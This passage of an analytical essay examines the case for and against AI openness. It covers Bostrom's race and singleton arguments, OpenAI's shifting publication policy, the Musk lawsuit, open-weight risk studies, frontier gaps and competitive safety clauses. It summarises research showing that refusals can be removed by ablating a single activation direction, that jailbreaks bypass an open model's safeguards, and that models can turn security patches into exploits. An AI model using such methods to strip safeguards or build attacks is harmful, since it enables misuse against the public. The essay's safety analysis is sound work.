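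Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic. The model also compares the chances of finding the ideas within ten years, not of finding them first. In a race for a single missing idea, a group of ten is exactly ten times as likely as one person to find it first. But a hundred people working alone are together ten times as likely as the group to find it first, so the winner may well be an individual nobody was watching.

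### Singletons and shared flaws

Openness would also make a singleton less likely. Bostrom uses this term for a world order in which a single coordinated agency makes decisions at the highest level, which could be anything from a dictatorship to a democratic world government. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which many independent actors hold advanced AI.

Bostrom worries about a multipolar world because some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. For example, it might become cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. With enough independent actors, somebody would eventually release it through malice, blackmail, war or accident. He also worries that competing owners would copy digital workers until one more copy earned only enough to cover its running costs. If these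 workers had experiences, their lives might be miserable, and a country that protected them would lose business to countries that didn't.

These are good reasons to want global coordination, but weaker reasons to limit AI to a few actors. Bostrom thinks coordination may be easier if few actors have advanced AI at first. But that is also when a small group could most easily take over, and a bad singleton would have no rival to stop it. His argument is strongest if attack far outpaces defence, which nobody can know in advance.

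He also doubts Altman's hope that many AIs would keep a dangerous one in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other, now-extinct hominid species, and having many AIs might do just as little to protect people. The AIs might also fail together. Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 10% chance of a serious control flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that most of the AIs have one is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten are copies of the same design, the chance is 1 in 10.

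Openness makes such copying more likely because laboratories can use the same code. But it also allows more developers, who may give their AIs different goals, so Bostrom considers its effect on diversity ambiguous. He suggests that if having many AIs did help, a single developer could build several and make sure none was much stronger than the rest.

### Attackers and defenders

Programmers often defend open code on the grounds that many people can look for flaws and fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether this argument carries over to AI research. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software often helps defenders, because attackers might well have found it anyway, and programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet.

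Many misuses of AI take advantage of social habits, which are harder to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, which might outweigh the harm.

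They also point out that publication most helps people who can use a result but couldn't discover it themselves. A scientific insight helps skilled groups, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who couldn't afford to train it. If the same is true of developers in a race, published insights are especially useful to the competitors just behind the leader, who are most able to overtake it during a pause.

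### Bostrom's judgement and the question of timing

Bostrom thinks openness is bad for the control problem because it makes the race closer, but good for it because it attracts outside help. On the political problem, he welcomes the lower chance of monopoly but thinks the lower chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. He judges that the political effects of a closer race increase existential risk overall. He calls his conclusions tentative and does not combine them into a single verdict on publishing code.

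In note 23, Bostrom adds that a closer race is easier to defend on the person-affecting view. A future civilisation would probably have enormous resources, so even a small share might give a person almost everything they could want. Getting some share would then matter much more than getting a large one, and a closer race makes it more likely that many people get some, though they would have to survive the race to benefit.

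The best policy may also change over time. Bostrom argues that if superintelligence is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes today would probably have spread anyway before the critical stage. The laboratory could therefore gain the near-term benefits of openness now and stop publishing later. But if an idea takes two years to spread without publication, the laboratory has to stop about two years before the critical stage.

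Closing later also has a drawback. If the laboratory can reverse its policy of openness at any time, rivals can't be sure that they will share the benefits if they lose the race.

Sutskever's plan for OpenAI to start open and close later has this problem. Years of publishing would be poor evidence that OpenAI would share the benefits of AI once it was built, especially since publishing also helped OpenAI hire. OpenAI would need to make a commitment it couldn't easily withdraw, such as giving competitors a stake in its success.

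Bostrom mentions another disadvantage in note 25. If a laboratory can open up later more easily than it can close, starting open gives up a valuable option. OpenAI could stop publishing new work at any time but could not take back what others had already downloaded.

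## Openness at OpenAI and elsewhere, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, OpenAI officially adopted Sutskever's plan to become less open. That April, Clark (2018) testified to the US Congress for OpenAI and presented its recently published Charter. In it, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

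Like Bostrom, OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI left the terms to case-by-case agreements and didn't say how it would judge whether a project was careful enough, so no rival could rely on the promise.

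In the same year, OpenAI cut a line about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" from its mission statement, as the programmer Simon Willison found by comparing successive versions.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a small version. This version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the full model had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

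In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing stronger systems step by step so that society can adapt. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake. Waiting nine months had few downsides and left OpenAI free to release the model or withhold it.

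Money became a more plausible motive soon afterwards. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, and kept the weights private. OpenAI said that selling access would pay for research and let it cut off customers who misused the model.

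When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more salient reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open years before there was a for-profit company, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to tell how much safety concerns contributed, because a laboratory that wanted profits and one that accepted Bostrom's race argument would keep many of the same secrets. Both would have reason to withhold GPT-4's size, for example, because it would help competitors, though not spammers.

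How a laboratory uses its lead is more revealing. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, which supports the safety explanation. But during those months it launched ChatGPT, and Google responded by rushing out a rival chatbot.

OpenAI partly reversed course in 2025. On 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model. Eleven days later, Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

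In the principles he published in April 2026, Altman prefers decentralised power to a future where a handful of companies control superintelligence. He wants to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible, through OpenAI's services and much cheaper computing. This is close to what he told Levy in 2015, that anyone would be able to use OpenAI's systems. He does not promise to publish research or release weights, and he can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". A company can change the terms of a service or withdraw it, so this kind of access does less to spread power than weights that people can keep.

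### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. In his first complaint he objected to the secrecy around GPT-4, but the trial two years later was about money and control. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves as OpenAI turned from a non-profit into a largely commercial company. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a non-profit forever.

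On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026) and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

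The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a founding promise. Musk said he would appeal, though the judge had said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even a victory for Musk would mainly have affected who controls and profits from OpenAI's work, without showing whether publishing that work is wise.

### From code to weights

Bostrom wrote about code and ideas, but much of the dispute is now about open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, run it on their own computers and train it further, but the developer doesn't have to reveal how it made the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a standard definition of open source, asks for certain details of training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with those details.

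Published weights help criminals and others who, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, couldn't have afforded to train the model. A rival laboratory learns less about how to overtake the leader from weights than from a published algorithm. Bostrom's race argument is therefore weaker for weights than for science, and the misuse argument against release is stronger.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear in the near future could be dangerous enough that developers should not release the weights, at least at first. Once the weights are public, users can train away a model's safeguards, and the developer can't make anyone install a safer version. Seger and colleagues thought developers could get many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access.

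In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much releasing a model openly adds to existing risk. Criminals could write phishing emails before language models existed, for instance, and email filters stop many of those messages whether a person or a model wrote them. An analyst should therefore compare an open model with the tools people already have, and account for existing defences and how easily they could improve. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of misuse, including biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, and found that most had not made this comparison. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to show how much risk open models added.

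The two papers are largely compatible, since a model could be safe to release by Kapoor's test in 2024 and a much stronger one could fail it later. OpenAI used elements of both before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models.

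Judging each release against what is already available can understate the total risk, because every release raises the baseline for the next one. A series of models could each add little risk and together add a lot. The judgment also depends on whether the baseline includes closed models. A closed model may be just as capable, but its developer can monitor it and block dangerous requests, so an open model of equal ability can still add risk.

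This difference became important in 2026, when open models got good at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

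In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This weakens the case for openness even in ordinary software, because an attacker can now use a published fix as a guide and may have a working attack before users receive the fix.

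Defenders also benefit. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against a breach. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. His reply is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for large software companies, which can use the same models to find flaws before releasing a product.

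### What outside researchers learned from open weights

Open weights also allow the outside scrutiny that Bostrom hoped would help with safety. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how 13 open chat models refuse harmful requests. They averaged each model's internal activity while it read harmful instructions, then subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the space of possible internal states. Removing this direction from a model's activity stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

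The researchers had to read and change the model's internal activity, which they could not have done through an ordinary chat window. They showed that the safety training of many models was shallow, and Bostrom expected outsiders to correct this kind of overconfidence. But the method also lets anyone with the weights remove a model's refusals with few resources.

One possible response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted learning this material even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it, and they did as well as other models on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

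### How far ahead the leaders are

The race argument depends on how long a leader can pause before somebody passes it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared.

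Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have used in training.

| Source | What it measures | How far behind open models are |
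|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

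In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six months to finish its control method. It would end up about three months behind the best open-weight developer if it had the lead Raschka measured, and would finish just in time if it had the lead Barry measured. But Bostrom chose six months only as an illustration, and nobody knows how long the real work would take.

The public gap is also an imperfect measure of the real one because the leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight developers hold models back too, though Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps only 12 days before publishing the weights.

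Even a short lead can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities widely available about five months later. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models was making the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. The restriction was always going to be temporary, but it gave defenders time to find flaws first. However, Anthropic used its lead to delay wide access, which is much easier than halting development.

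The leading AI developers compete most closely with one another, not with open-weight developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with a Google model close behind. Even if every open-weight developer had shut down that month, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have paused development for six months without risking its position.

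A small gap also does not show that openness caused it. A follower can train its model on a closed model's answers, hire people from the leading laboratories or make the same discoveries independently. OpenAI was already keeping GPT-4's design secret in 2023, yet Raschka finds that the gap has not steadily widened since then. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in late 2026. If followers had kept up mainly because the leaders published their work, the gap would probably have grown as the leaders published less.

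Openness among the followers may matter more. Moonshot based its 2025 model Kimi K2 largely on a design that DeepSeek had published. This fits Bostrom's prediction that openness would bring in more competitors, even if it doesn't explain how the best of them keep up with the closed laboratories.

### Competition and safeguards

Some laboratories have policies that let them weaken their precautions in response to competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that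 the company's own addition to the risk would then be small.

Both provisions rely on the same reasoning as the marginal-risk argument for open models, and they have the same weakness. Once one careless developer has released a dangerous system, every other developer can argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk. The most careless developer then influences everyone's precautions, much as Alexander feared. Neither provision is evidence that a company has lowered its safeguards.

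Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence that competition does not always have this effect. The company noticed the model getting better at hacking during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes this ability partly to security material mixed in with general training data and partly to security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

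Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by testing how well two versions of the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still very capable at hacking. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In Moonshot's tests, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro would have outscored it without the cuts.

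Filtering may work less well for hacking than it did for biology in *Deep Ignorance* because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Moonshot also gave up little that its customers wanted. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of general coding work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot's willingness to lose some hacking ability as a precaution is weak evidence that it would accept a six-month delay or a system that runs a hundred times slower.
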